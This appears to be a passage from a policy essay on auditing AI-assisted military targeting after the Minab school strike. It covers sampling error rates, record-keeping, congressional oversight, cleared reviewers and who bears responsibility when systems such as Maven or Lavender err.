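Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses at a congressional human rights hearing on 16 September 2026 said human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI. One witness, Chapa, discussed auditing statistical systems, such as learned models.

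An auditor can check from a single case whether a written rule applied. One case reveals much less about a statistical system. If a model wrongly nominates a school, its error rate could be 5 per cent or 20 per cent. In a random sample of 200 nominations, the auditor would expect about ten errors at the lower rate and 40 at the higher, a large enough difference to tell the two rates apart.

The sample has to be random, so the force must keep complete records of ordinary cases as well as controversial ones. If it kept files only on strikes that drew complaints, an auditor might find errors in half of them and still not know the overall error rate. The auditor also needs records of the nominations that people rejected, to measure how often review changes the outcome.

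Someone then has to establish the truth about each sampled case, which can be very difficult after an attack. According to +972's sources, the Israeli military approved Lavender for wide use after checking several hundred of the people it had marked and finding that about 90 per cent had been marked correctly. At that rate, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people reportedly on the list would have been marked wrongly. But the percentage depends on who did the checking and whom they counted as a member of an armed group. Without the original sample and the checkers' notes, nobody can repeat the calculation.

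### What Congress has asked for

The first congressional questions about Minab came within two weeks. Common Dreams' *Question for Hegseth* reports that more than 120 House Democrats asked defence secretary Pete Hegseth whether Maven had identified the school as a target and, if so, whether a person had verified it. A "yes" to the second question would reveal little, since staff had reportedly reviewed the building without updating the database. The date of the last verification and the picture staff used for it would be more informative.

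The House defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the armed services committee the final Minab report within 30 days of completion. This deadline is weak because it never starts while the department describes the investigation as ongoing. A fixed date, with an interim report if the work was unfinished, would solve that problem. The Senate's draft also seeks the release of Minab and other civilian-harm investigations.

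Other proposals concern future strikes. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that the House committee's bill would extend Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, to mission planning and target selection. The directive would then probably cover planning software such as Maven. Wilbanks and Chappell (2026), in *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, welcome moves in Congress to regulate military AI but find important gaps in civilian protection.

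Wilkinson (2026) reports in *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* that in October the senior Democrats on two House committees requested a closed briefing about the use of AI to inform military operations, including how the government retains AI-related documents. Their letter concerned President Trump's use of AI, but a targeting staff faces the same record-keeping problem. If an officer asks a chatbot about a site and saves only the final slide, an investigator will not find the question or the answer.

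*Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2 November 2026) sets out what lawmakers should ask defence officials about AI in targeting and the protections against civilian harm. Officials would find it hardest to evade questions that a document can answer, such as whether the department can reproduce what the software displayed for a given strike. Democrats will soon be able to demand such documents. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) notes that they won both chambers in the November elections and gain subpoena power on 3 January 2027.

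### What secrecy prevents, and what cleared reviewers could inspect

Outsiders established a good deal about the Minab strike without secret records. Weapons analysts identified the missile from its fragments, satellite companies had pictures of the school, and Airwars compiled the names of the dead. Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings. But outsiders cannot see the database entry as it was on 28 February, the alerts that appeared, or the name of the person who dismissed them.

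Governments have some good reasons for secrecy. If an enemy learned that a classifier relied on the shape of a truck's roof, it could change the roof. A list of sources might expose an informant. But these reasons don't apply equally to every record. Telling the public that staff last verified a site in 2019, for example, would help an enemy very little, especially after the strike.

Reviewers with security clearance could inspect the rest. These could include the Pentagon's inspector general, who examined the department's civilian-harm programme in May 2026, or congressional committees and their cleared staff. They could compare the saved facts with the screen, read the history of alerts, rerun the rules, and draw a random sample of other nominations. They could then publish their conclusions and the error rates while leaving out sources and technical details.

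A reviewer can have clearance and still lack independence. If lawmakers are right about the Minab report, an outside general investigated the strike, but the command that carried it out controlled the result. It would be better to send the report to Congress and the inspector general at the same time as to the command. Contracts would also need to give reviewers access to the supplier's software, since Palantir or a model company may hold the only copy of an old version.

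### Who answers for the error

Almost every system records who gave the final approval, but far fewer record who chose the threshold, cut the staff or decided to leave the score off the display. An investigator who has only the approval record will therefore tend to look first at the operator or commander who gave the approval, rather than at the people who made those other decisions.

Devitt warns that society will probably punish operators in such cases, while the people who create, deploy and maintain the systems face little accountability. She argues that people are not to blame for a harmful decision if others informed them badly, unless they kept themselves uninformed. They are also not to blame if they could not have intervened.

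In the case of Building 12, responsibility could depend on what the screen displayed and what the commander ordered, so investigators would need records of both. If the screen displayed "military store" with no score, source or link to the picture, much of the responsibility would lie with the developer and the officials who accepted the design. If it displayed a clear warning and the analyst dismissed it, the analyst would bear more responsibility. If a commander had ordered the analyst to dismiss every warning because of a deadline, much of the responsibility would move up the chain of command.

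In the Minab case, there is also disagreement over whose job it was to check the data. Some staff reportedly expected Maven to find old intelligence, while Palantir denies that this was its responsibility. People familiar with the company's contracts told Bloomberg that the government remained responsible for data quality. That may settle the contractual question, but investigators should still find out what the company's trainers and salespeople told users, because a commander who relied on a written assurance is in a different position from one who assumed that the software would check.

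There may also be no single culprit. Devitt draws on the political scientist Neta Crawford, who describes how militaries often wrongly treat civilian harm as accidental when it results from an institution's rules and procedures. Harm caused by unconnected databases, staff cuts and an order for a huge opening attack would fit that description.

International law holds states responsible for violations by their forces, whether or not anyone can identify the individual at fault. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that in September a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, including the one on the school. The White House dismissed the UN Human Rights Council's work. The mission's report is not binding, and a criminal conviction would still require proof of what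 a particular person did and knew.

In a criminal trial, missing records rightly help the accused. When a military reviews its own procedures, it could use the opposite default and treat a check as not done if nobody can produce the record. This would be similar to the rule that refers Building 12 to a person when there is no evidence of military use. Commanders would have a strong reason to make sure the system saves the record of each check.
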